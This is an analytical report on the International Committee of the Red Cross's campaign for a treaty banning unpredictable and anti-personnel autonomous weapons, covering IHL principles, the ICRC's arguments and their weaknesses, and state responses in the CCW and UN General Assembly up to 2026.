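# The International Committee of the Red Cross on autonomous weapons and AI in war

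## What is the ICRC, and how did it come to ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva. It protects and assists victims of armed conflict and promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, which limits how parties to a conflict may fight and whom they may attack. Since May 2021 it has asked states for a treaty on autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Once a person activates them, these weapons select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The ICRC had first voiced concern about such weapons ten years earlier, but for most of that decade it left open whether it wanted new law.

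### Mandate and standing

The ICRC was founded in 1863. Under the *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), it is an association in Swiss civil law whose 15 to 25 members choose their own successors from among Swiss citizens. But it also has international legal personality and a status equivalent to that of an international organisation. Its money comes mainly from governments and from national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, the core treaties of IHL, give it specific rights, such as visiting prisoners of war. Its statutes also give it a task more relevant to weapons treaties, which is to spread knowledge of IHL and "to prepare any development thereof". It was already helping to develop the law in 1864, when states adopted the first Geneva Convention on its initiative, according to the ICRC's *Our mandate and mission*.

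Only states can adopt a treaty, but the ICRC takes part in negotiations as an observer. Two of its legal advisers, Dörmann and Maresca (2004), explain in *The International Committee of the Red Cross and Its Contribution* that an observer can make formal statements, submit proposals and comment on the drafts of others. States listen because the ICRC combines legal expertise with knowledge of what weapons do to people. As civilian casualties from landmines rose in the late 1980s, its staff treated large numbers of the victims. In 1993 it convened soldiers, manufacturers, doctors and aid agencies in Montreux to discuss mines. The report of the meeting became a reference for governments, and states then asked the ICRC for a background paper on how to amend the existing rules. The ICRC also held four expert meetings on blinding lasers before states adopted a ban in 1995.

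The same history shows how little the ICRC can do alone. In 1956 it published draft rules that would have obliged armies to chart their minefields and hand over the charts after the fighting. It sent the rules to states, but nothing came of them. In the negotiations of 1995 and 1996, some forty governments supported a ban on anti-personnel mines, but the result was only tighter restrictions. The ban came in 1997, through a separate process that Canada had started. By then the ICRC had run its first public campaign for new law, which included television advertisements. Dörmann and Maresca write as insiders who took part in these negotiations, though they also record the failures.

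### The rules on attack and the forum in Geneva

The argument about autonomous weapons depends mostly on three rules of IHL, which the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains in full.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Objects such as tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature. Others become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. For example, a civilian vehicle that soldiers have requisitioned to reach the front is a lawful target only while they use it that way.

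Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker can expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must judge this in advance for each attack. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and they must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

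The law also forbids attacking enemy soldiers who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because of wounds, sickness, unconsciousness or surrender. A soldier who is a lawful target can gain this protection within seconds.

All these duties bind human beings. The treaty text on precautions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC infers that commanders and combatants, not weapons, obey or break the law, and that they must judge the lawfulness of an attack themselves, whatever technical tasks they leave to a machine.

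States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Proposals from the ICRC's expert meetings in the 1970s gave the treaty's negotiators their starting point. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Their first meeting on autonomous weapons was on 13–16 May 2014. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, in *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, called it the first time governments had met on the subject. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has held the formal talks ever since. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles and confirmed that IHL applies to these weapons.

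### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC now defines autonomous weapons as weapon systems that, after activation, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention. This definition appears in the updated edition of its legal paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The weapon strikes when its sensor measurements fit a "target profile", a general pattern such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The sensors may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or a radio signal.

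Trophy, a system that protects tanks and other armoured vehicles from rockets, is a simple example of the sequence. A speaker described it at a meeting reported in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). After a soldier activates the system, a radar detects objects flying towards the vehicle and a computer works out whether they will hit it. A path that ends at the vehicle is, in effect, the target profile. If an object's path fits, the system fires a burst of small metal balls at it, without anyone choosing that particular target or the moment of firing.

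More is at stake when a weapon searches an area for its target. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) contrasts using an ordinary weapon to attack a specific armoured vehicle at a specific street corner immediately with using an autonomous one, where the operator authorises an attack on whatever fits a technical signature, somewhere in an area measured in square kilometres, at some point in the coming minutes or hours. The ICRC distinguishes the two by whether a person chooses the specific target. It describes autonomous weapons as "weapons that fire themselves when triggered by an object or person" (ICRC, 2021).

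This definition covers many existing weapons, including some that don't use AI. Mines are crude examples. It also covers the close-in guns that warships use to shoot down missiles, tank protection systems like Trophy, sensor-fused munitions and some loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area until they detect a target), at least when soldiers use them in a mode that fits the definition. It does not cover weapons whose only autonomy is in navigation or in locking on to a target that a person has already picked. It also excludes decision-support systems (DSS), which are computerised tools that inform or recommend military decisions that a person then makes.

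Some participants at the 2016 meeting objected that such a wide definition covered weapons that states regard as lawful, and one said that states would need a narrower definition before they could agree on regulation. The ICRC replied that it wanted to look at every weapon that raised the same legal and ethical questions, including weapons that had caused no legal trouble, and that it was not using its working definition to develop new rules or establish a prohibition. Five years later it asked for new rules based on much the same definition. The ICRC came to propose a treaty that would ban only some of the weapons covered by the definition and regulate the rest, which partly answers the objection, but regulation would still apply to ship and tank defences that armies already rely on.

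### From first concern to a call for law

The ICRC initially used a different definition. In September 2011 its president, Jakob Kellenberger, spoke about new weapons at a round table in San Remo, and Philip Spoerri, its director for international law, gave the closing remarks. Both speeches were published as Kellenberger and Spoerri (2012), in *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies*. Kellenberger called sentry guns and sensor-fused munitions "automated". He kept the word "autonomous" for systems that could learn or adapt, and said nobody had yet turned such systems into weapons. He said it might prove impossible to program such a system to apply IHL, but allowed that a robot could also behave more ethically and far more cautiously than a human being. Spoerri doubted that autonomy would end accountability, since a human being switches on every robot at some point. Some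 weeks later the ICRC raised the matter in an official report to states, *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2011), and it usually dates its public concern from that year.

The ICRC invited 21 states and 13 independent experts to a meeting in Geneva in March 2014. For that meeting, the ICRC (2014) defined autonomous weapons by their "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets, and no longer by whether they could learn. This shifted the debate from future robots to weapons already in service, whose use the ICRC could study. It found that armed forces used such weapons within narrow limits, mostly for defence, against objects rather than people, and in simple and predictable surroundings. Some participants thought existing IHL was sufficient, while others wanted an explicit ban or a new norm requiring "meaningful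 human control".

Kathleen Lawand, who headed the ICRC's Arms Unit, took the idea to the CCW that May. In *Autonomous weapons: what role for humans* (2014), she named the possible absence of human control over the critical functions as "the central issue". From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree on international limits, but it did not yet specify them. In April 2016, *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) acknowledged at the start that the organization's views continued to evolve.

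A second expert meeting, at Versoix near Geneva in March 2016, brought together 20 states and 14 individual experts to examine how control works in practice. One speaker described C-RAM, a system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at military bases. The commander decides when to activate it, watches it while it runs and can stop it at any time. Its computer receives constant updates on civilian flight paths and calculates the zones in which it may fire, and bullets that miss self-destruct. The speaker said there had been no reports of civilian harm from the system in 11 years. Another speaker put the success rate of Iron Dome, an Israeli rocket-defence system, at almost 90 per cent, but added that it had at times mistaken friendly aircraft for threats. C-RAM's good record reflects the conditions of its use as much as the machine itself, since it operates for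 short periods at a fixed site against targets that are plainly munitions.

The ICRC then turned to ethics, with a round table of outside experts in August 2017. The resulting ICRC report of April 2018 concentrated on objections that would hold however good the technology became, since nobody can confidently predict how it will develop. The first was that human agency requires a person to make the decision to kill, with a direct link between that person's intention and what the weapon does. The second was that moral responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine and is weakened when the user does not know what the weapon will strike. The third concerned dignity, the idea that how people die matters as well as whether they die.

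Defenders of autonomous weapons answered that greater precision would spare civilians. The ICRC responded that this claim lacked supporting evidence and, unlike the loss of dignity, depended on context. That response would be harder to defend if there were good evidence of fewer civilian deaths, because one would then have to weigh lives against the manner of killing. The ICRC still concluded only tentatively that the ethical concerns were "perhaps precluding" weapons that target people, but it dropped the "perhaps" in 2021.

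As late as March 2019, the ICRC told the GGE only that autonomous weapons raised the question of whether states needed new "policies, standards or rules". That August it submitted a technical study to the group, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which drew on civilian experience with industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars. The ICRC concluded that a person supervising an autonomous system can control it only if they are aware of the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a means of doing so, such as a communication link or a physical switch. Even then, supervision can fail because people trust machines too readily and feel less responsible for what a machine does. The ICRC also distinguished reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). A weapon may work exactly as its makers intended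 and still surprise its user, because the surroundings trigger the strike. Machine learning adds a further difficulty because the user may be unable to tell how the software reaches its result.

If a watching operator is not enough, control has to come from elsewhere as well. In June 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent research body, published a joint report that sorted the options into three types:

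- controls on the weapon's parameters of use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration of operation;
- controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out of the area;
- controls through human–machine interaction, meaning supervision and the ability to step in.

*Operationalising human control*, on the Australian military-education site Grounded Curiosity, stresses that users need a combination of them. Neil Davison of the ICRC's Arms Unit prepared the 2018 ethics report. He wrote the 2020 report with Netta Goussac, also of the ICRC, and Vincent Boulanin and Moa Peldán Carlsson of SIPRI.

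By then the ICRC knew roughly which limits it wanted, but not whether they should take the form of binding law, policy standards or shared military practice. On 12 May 2021, ahead of a CCW review conference, it recommended that states adopt legally binding rules to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to regulate the others. In its view, existing IHL did not answer every question that these weapons raised, and binding rules would offer certainty and stability that policy could not. It also feared that, without such rules, new military practice would weaken the protection that people already had. Many remote-controlled weapons could already identify and track targets by themselves, and a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, would let them fire by themselves too.

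The ICRC based its case for a treaty on legal analysis and the direction of military investment, whereas its case against landmines had rested on patients in its hospitals. Mines aside, it knew of no autonomous weapon in use against people in 2021. The ban on blinding lasers was the closer precedent, since states adopted it before armies had widely used the weapon. The ICRC still welcomed political declarations, technical standards and national moratoria as complements to a treaty. It acknowledged that some states thought national measures were enough, and it left the exact scope of the proposed bans and limits for discussion with governments.

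## Which autonomous weapons does the ICRC want banned or limited, and do its reasons hold?

In May 2021 the ICRC proposed two bans. The first covers unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second covers anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are "designed or used to apply force against persons". All other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within four kinds of limit. In an October 2025 position paper, the ICRC kept this scheme, tightened parts of it and set out the legal reasons for it.

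| Rule | ICRC, May 2021 | ICRC, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable AWS | Prohibit | Prohibit; likely examples are weapons with machine learning and certain swarms |
| Anti-personnel AWS | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| Types of target | Limits, such as only military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature |
| Duration, area and scale | Limits that allow human judgement and control over a specific attack | Limits, including on the number of strikes |
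| Situations of use | Limits, such as only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Only where there are no civilians or civilian objects |
| Human supervision | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | The same as far as feasible; otherwise the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself |

In 2021 the ICRC offered its restrictions on targets and situations as examples of what states might agree, but by 2025 it presented them as requirements. Taken literally, the restriction on situations would forbid some existing uses, such as a tank crew switching on a system like Trophy in an inhabited street, even though Trophy fires at incoming rockets. The ICRC does call for "a combination" of limits, which may leave room for exceptions, but it names none. It reissued the paper with the date December 2025 and the same recommendations, and posted it in March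 2026.

### Why the user must answer for every strike

Because international humanitarian law binds people, not weapons, the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge whether its attacks are lawful. Once activated, the weapon can strike without further human intervention, so the ICRC concludes that the user must make this judgement before activating it, without knowing what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.

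Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, and about whether several strikes after one activation are one attack or many. The ICRC holds that each engagement is a separate attack and that all of them begin at activation. In support, it cites the CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996, which applies several of the rules on attack from the moment soldiers lay a mine, before anyone steps on it.

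Under the ICRC's reading, each possible strike has to pass the proportionality test separately, unless the strikes serve a common purpose. For example, a commander who sends loitering munitions against the radars of one air-defence system may weigh each strike in light of the attack on the whole system. If one activation were a single attack, a commander could weigh all the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of the whole operation. Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, emphasise that military advantage means the advantage of an attack as a whole, so they may want a wider exception than the ICRC's.

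The user must therefore ensure that every strike the weapon could carry out while it is active would be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever in the weapon's area it happens. The user must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Nobody could do this for a weapon that roams a city for a day. This is why the ICRC wants to limit the kinds of target, the area and the length of time, so that the user has fewer possible outcomes to assess.

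The ICRC's demand that users vouch for "any and all possible strikes" sounds stricter than the law usually is. Proportionality depends on the harm an attacker can expect, and attackers need only take feasible precautions, so a gunner does not have to guarantee that no shell will go astray. Later in the same paper, the ICRC asks only that users predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". That standard is closer to existing law and still supports the ICRC's proposed limits.

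An example with invented numbers, not the ICRC's, shows why duration matters. If an AWS searches for military trucks along a road where two similar civilian vehicles pass every hour, and each has a 5 per cent chance of triggering a strike, then twelve civilian vehicles pass in six hours and the expected number of wrong strikes is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6. In 20 minutes it is about 0.03, although the weapon is no more accurate. Doubling the area would also double the risk if traffic were equally dense. Limiting the weapon to one strike per activation would prevent a second mistake, but would not make the first less likely.

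### Soldiers, trucks and tanks

The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. People rarely meet this condition. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands is surrendering, but to a sensor those movements may look similar to the movements of a soldier about to shoulder a rifle. There is also no agreed sign of surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as one, but Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate.

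Whether a civilian may be attacked can depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy loses protection from attack for as long as they take part in the fighting, but one who steals them for personal gain keeps it. A target profile based on shape, heat or movement cannot distinguish between the two. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which an AWS could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. This judgement about risk does not amount to a claim that existing law already forbids every such weapon.

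The ICRC also warns that using such weapons could amount to a denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm that could not recognise surrender or unconsciousness might strike many soldiers already *hors de combat* (out of the fight). Hitoshi Nasu, a legal scholar whom the ICRC cites, applies this objection to weapons "without appropriate capabilities to identify and spare victims of war". The objection would not apply to a weapon that had those capabilities, so this part of the case depends on what the technology can do.

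Some objects are easier than people to identify as lawful targets. A submarine's sonar signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship's, and a tank stays a military object whoever is in it. But a requisitioned civilian vehicle looks the same to a sensor after soldiers have stopped using it, and an autonomous weapon set to detect the utility trucks enemy soldiers use may be triggered by similar trucks carrying fleeing families. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to military objectives by nature follows from these differences.

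The ban on unpredictable AWS rests on two existing rules. One prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that in their normal or expected use nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. The other prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and a commander can break it with a weapon that would be lawful elsewhere, for example by setting an AWS to strike a type of troop carrier where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it. This is why the proposed ban covers both a weapon's design and its use. In either case, the ICRC compares the user to someone firing blind.

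### Mines and blinding lasers as precedents

Mines, the crudest autonomous weapons, give the ICRC an early precedent. A Hague convention of 1907 required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. On land, states first tried fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stayed active. In 1997 most states banned mines triggered by people, though anti-vehicle mines remain lawful.

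This precedent supports a separate rule for weapons that target people. In its 2026 answers to common questions about military AI, the ICRC accepts that armies could in theory use anti-personnel weapons such as mines lawfully, but says that in practice they overwhelmingly do not. It concludes that an outright ban is more practical than detailed conditions. The comparison is limited because a future AWS might sometimes be able to tell a soldier from a child, which an ordinary mine cannot do.

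The 2008 cluster munitions treaty is a more awkward precedent for the ICRC. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. The ICRC cites this exemption as a model for limits on scale and as further evidence that states protect people more strictly than objects. But by agreeing to it, states also accepted sensor-triggered attacks on objects as a way to reduce harm over a wide area.

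The ban on blinding lasers supports a different claim, that bans work best when they come early. When the CCW parties adopted it in Protocol IV, no army had to give up a weapon it relied on, and armies could still use lasers against equipment. The ban was also easier to define than one on anti-personnel AWS would be, because it covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. An anti-personnel AWS may cause the same wounds as any other weapon. The ICRC objects to how it selects its victim, which may depend on software that nobody can see from outside.

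### Is existing law enough?

Some states believe that existing law and national measures are sufficient. They rely mainly on legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC considers such reviews essential for every state. The reviewer must understand an autonomous weapon well enough to predict how it will behave in its expected use. If machine learning later changes how the weapon selects or engages targets, the state must review it again.

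The ICRC acknowledges that a rigorous legal review of weapons should already produce many of the proposed limits. Opponents of a treaty can therefore argue that a new ban adds little if the law already prohibits a weapon, and that if the law does not, the ban would take away a weapon that armies could use lawfully.

The ICRC replies to the first part that states disagree about what existing rules require of autonomous weapon systems. Two careful reviewers in different countries could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon, and a treaty would give them a common standard. On the second part, the ICRC points out that states have often restricted weapons that were lawful in some circumstances, after weighing their military use against the risks. Legal reviews also don't settle the ethical objections.

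This is a good answer to the claim that a treaty would be redundant. It is a weaker argument that a treaty would change how the most important states behave, since a government that rejects the ICRC's reading of the law can also refuse to sign. The ICRC concedes that mines have not disappeared because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their rivals do.

### Precision, testing and the word "unpredictable"

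Supporters of AWS argue that they could be more precise than remote-controlled weapons and could comply with the law better than people do. In 2021 the ICRC rejected the comparison between people and machines. It said that a human uses the weapon in either case, so the right comparison is between people who choose the specific targets they attack and people who don't. It also argued that AWS reduce precision, because the user knows less about what the weapon will hit.

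The reframing is useful, but it does not settle which kind of attack harms fewer civilians. A weapon may hit its aim point more accurately even though its user knows less about the target. The ICRC gives no casualty figures for its statement that autonomous weapons worsen the difficulties people already face. It lists reasons other than precision why armies want these weapons, such as speed, greater numbers and the ability to keep attacking when an enemy jams the radio link. When the link is jammed, the realistic alternative might be unguided artillery, and the autonomous weapon could then harm fewer civilians.

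The ICRC has a firmer reply based on precautions. If another available weapon would let a person intervene and spare civilians, the law may require the commander to use it. An attacker cannot excuse a failure to take feasible precautions by saying that the AWS was too fast to allow them. This argument would permit an AWS where it is the least harmful option, although the proposed ban on targeting people would still apply.

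Machine learning raises a separate difficulty, because the ICRC wants users to be able to understand, predict and explain an AWS. Engineers can sometimes test a machine-learning system thousands of times and learn how often it fails without being able to explain any single result. If testing made a weapon predictable enough to use lawfully, it is not obvious why the law should also require an explanation.

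The ICRC objects to relying on tests alone partly because investigators need to know why a weapon hit a particular person or object to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful strike. It also argues that enemies deceive sensors, jam signals and change their behaviour, so a failure rate measured in tests may not hold in war. For complex swarms, it doubts that a probability distribution would let a commander reasonably anticipate the effects. These reasons are strong for weapons used in a city, but weaker for an anti-missile gun on a ship far from civilian traffic, where the range of possible targets is small.

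The meaning of "unpredictable" is also unsettled. The ICRC accepts that every AWS is unpredictable to some degree, so the scope of the ban depends on what "sufficiently" means. By 2025 it had specified what users must understand, including the sensors, the target profile and the risk of error, but it set no threshold. IHL often uses open standards of this kind, such as "feasible" and "excessive". But a ban needs a clearer boundary than a duty of care does, because developers have to know in advance which weapons they may build.

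The ICRC's examples don't yet provide that boundary. In 2025 it said that weapons that incorporate machine learning are likely to be unpredictable. In 2026 it pointed more narrowly to AI that makes a weapon's functioning opaque, and to "non-deterministic" AI, which can give different results from the same input. These categories overlap only partly. An image-recognition program that stops learning before deployment may always give the same answer to the same picture, even though nobody can say how it reaches that answer. The ICRC's texts leave open whether a weapon using such a program would be banned, which is a central question for armies.

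### Where should the line on targeting people fall?

The ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would still allow a strike on a tank with a crew inside. The ICRC's list of military objectives by nature includes tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships, most of which carry people. Allowing such strikes fits the ICRC's legal argument, since the status of a tank changes less often than that of a soldier on foot, but it fits the ethical argument less well.

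That argument holds that a machine process should not determine who lives or dies. The ICRC adds that removing the human decision also removes the possibility of restraint, because a person may choose not to kill even when the law permits it. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objected that these weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The same objection could apply to an attack on a tank with a crew inside. In a note to its 2021 paper, the ICRC acknowledged that similar ethical concerns could arise with inhabited aircraft, vehicles and buildings, but it considers them most acute when the weapon targets people directly. Drawing the line there is a workable legal compromise, but the ethical principle by itself would support a wider ban.

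Some critics want a broader ban than the ICRC does. A commentary in Asia Times argues that humans must make every decision to end a human life, which would seem to rule out autonomous attacks on crewed vehicles too. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a global ban on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST, although his joint appeal with the ICRC in August 2026 asked for the same two prohibitions as the ICRC does. The ICRC observed in 2021 that people who share its ethical concern often do not specify whether it should rule out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those that target people. A ban on all autonomous weapons would include the missile defences on warships, which armed forces already use under tight limits.

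The ICRC gives two further arguments for banning autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it warns that police and security forces might use such weapons once they existed. Human rights law lets these forces use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. That standard is even harder to write into a target profile than the rules of war. The ICRC also fears that states, armed groups, criminals or terrorists could acquire or modify the weapons.

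The policing argument is strong because it does not depend on how well a weapon can recognise soldiers. The argument about proliferation is less complete. A treaty could reduce how many of these weapons manufacturers produce and states sell, but the ICRC notes that autonomous weapons can be relatively cheap and easy to develop. A treaty would not deter someone who intends to commit murder, and that person could perhaps adapt a weapon made to attack vehicles.

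### Does present practice still support the ban?

The ICRC describes its proposed ban on anti-personnel AWS as "grounded in present practice", because armies use AWS against objects rather than people. If so, armies would have to change little under a ban. But the claim was never quite true, since anti-personnel mines are autonomous weapons by the ICRC's own definition and have not disappeared. In 2021 the ICRC made an exception for mines and limited the claim to what it knew, but in 2025 it repeated the claim without limiting it to its own knowledge.

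The ICRC added in 2025 that the ban would be most effective if states agreed on it before anyone developed such weapons. But in 2021 it had reported that sentry guns at certain borders and military bases already selected human targets by themselves. As far as it knew, a person still had to authorise each shot, though companies were offering versions that could fire autonomously.

The best-known report of use comes from Libya. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Article 36, quotes a UN panel of experts on fighting there in March 2020. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. It said the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to their operator.

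This passage shows a capability, but it does not establish that a Kargu-2 selected and attacked a person by itself, because it mentions the unmanned aircraft and the autonomous systems together. The ICRC cites the panel's report only as an example of the trend towards offensive AWS.

The evidence from Ukraine and Gaza is similarly incomplete. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions*, written by March 2025, describes both conflicts as testing grounds for growing autonomy. But the campaign knew of no verified case in which a weapon had chosen a target and decided when and where to strike without human approval. It opposes such weapons, so it would have had good reason to publicise one. Its assessment is now more than a year and a half old, though, and some strikes may be impossible to classify from outside. A drone that selects its own target is an AWS, but it can leave the same wreckage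 as a drone that locks on to a person its pilot has selected, which is not.

In August 2026 the ICRC's president and Guterres still warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to Al-Monitor's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC had already changed its tone a little in its reissued position paper. In October 2025 it had warned that time was running out to adopt rules before unacceptable AWS were in use. In the new version it warns instead that emerging patterns of development and use may become difficult to reverse.

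The ICRC's claim goes further than the evidence, which shows only that no use of autonomous weapons against people, apart from mines, has been publicly verified. The legal and ethical reasons for a ban would still hold if a case were confirmed, just as states banned anti-personnel mines despite their long use. But the ICRC would lose the advantage it had with blinding lasers, because armies would have to give up a weapon they had already found useful.

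## How have states responded to the ICRC's call for a treaty?

About a hundred states now want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but formal treaty negotiations have not begun. In November 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The ICRC and the UN Secretary-General had asked in 2023 for a treaty by 2026.

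### From Maurer's proposal to a deadline

Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, presented its recommendations to states in May 2021. The CCW's review conference that December extended the GGE's discussions but did not open negotiations. When the group finished its 2022 sessions in July, the ICRC urged states to take "immediate, concrete steps" towards a treaty and observed that more and more of them supported binding rules (*Autonomous weapons*, 2022). Three months later, Austria delivered a joint statement on these weapons at the UN General Assembly on behalf of 70 states.

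Mirjana Spoljaric, who succeeded Maurer that October, cited this statement at the University of Luxembourg in April 2023. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*, she warned that armed forces wanted to loosen the constraints on where these weapons strike and what they target. After the GGE met again that year, the ICRC asked states to formally launch negotiations and offered to support "all efforts to this end".

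On 5 October 2023 Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres jointly urged political leaders to conclude a treaty by 2026. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, they called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross". They also described machine-learning algorithms as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself" and rejected any weapon controlled by such software. This description is less precise than the language in the ICRC's legal papers, since many machine-learning programs stop changing before deployment. They mentioned earlier work in the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly, but did not say where states should negotiate the treaty.

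### Votes in New York and a draft treaty

General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, but they pass by majority, so a few opponents cannot block them. Within a month of the appeal, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 164 to 5, with eight abstentions, for a resolution that Austria had introduced with 43 co-sponsors. The ICRC noted this with approval. The full Assembly adopted the text that December, asking Guterres to collect views on autonomous weapons and on the role of humans in the use of force.

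Support in the committee stayed high, at 161 votes to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. The United States voted for the first resolution but against the one in 2025. The votes show that most governments want the UN to deal with the subject. They are weaker evidence of support for the ICRC's two bans, because a government can agree to collect views or hold consultations without accepting either ban.

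The ICRC answered Guterres's request in March 2024 with its *Submission on autonomous weapon systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, which proposed wording for a treaty. Both bans would cover developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring and using the weapons. The treaty would also bind armed groups fighting in civil wars on the territory of states that join it.

The first ban would cover any AWS unless its users understand how it will function, above all what will trigger it, and can predict and limit its effects. The second ban would cover any AWS triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the words states used in 1997 to define anti-personnel mines. It would also cover any AWS with a target profile that represents people, which extends the mine definition to weapons that search for people to attack.

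The ICRC argued that human control should guide the drafting of the treaty even if no article mentions the phrase. In its view, IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which does not always mean controlling the weapon directly at every stage. This position offered states a way to avoid a long dispute over the term's meaning. As late as September 2025, the GGE was still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

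The submission proposed limits on place and time that would help avoid concentrations of civilians. On this point it was milder than the ICRC's position a year and a half later, in October 2025, when the ICRC asked states to allow these weapons only where there are no civilians.

Governments also met at regional conferences in Manila in December 2023 and Freetown in 2024, and at a worldwide conference that Austria hosted in Vienna in April 2024. In his report based on the replies, Guterres repeated the 2026 deadline. He called the General Assembly the most inclusive forum and encouraged it to take up the subject alongside the existing talks, according to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, an article in the newsletter Spoiler Alert. At the Assembly's informal consultations in New York in May 2025, Spoljaric credited the GGE with "some progress" (*Preserving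 human control over the use of force*, 2025).

### The last session of the expert group

That progress came under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026. The parties had told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over the three years, according to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the UN's transcript of a later meeting. The group worked on a "rolling text" that In den Bosch revised during the talks.

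In September 2025, 42 states declared that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By November the number had grown to 46, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* A year after the first declaration, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). But In den Bosch had already acknowledged in March 2026 that states would realistically miss Guterres's deadline, ThePrint reported.

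The ICRC now focused on the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, due in November. In June 2026, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, it asked states to start talks there on a new protocol and to back the plan with a General Assembly resolution. On 25 August Spoljaric and Guterres renewed their appeal. They said the risks had "intensified" since 2023 and that the conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

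That month the ICRC also sent the GGE a working paper on the latest draft. It called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and asked states for a mandate to negotiate in 2027. But it wanted two provisions added:

- a ban on developing or using AWS that target people, in the terms it had proposed in 2024;
- a rule restricting the use of all other AWS to military objectives by nature.

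In den Bosch's text still contained the second rule in December 2025, but it disappeared over the following months. The ICRC warned that without the two provisions, the text would do much less about the specific risks of autonomous weapons.

The ICRC endorsed the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations even though it lacked the ICRC's most important proposed ban. Governments that opposed the ban could therefore treat its absence as settled. But if the ICRC had withheld its support, states that wanted more years of discussion could have cited its objections. It chose to get negotiations started and argue about the content afterwards.

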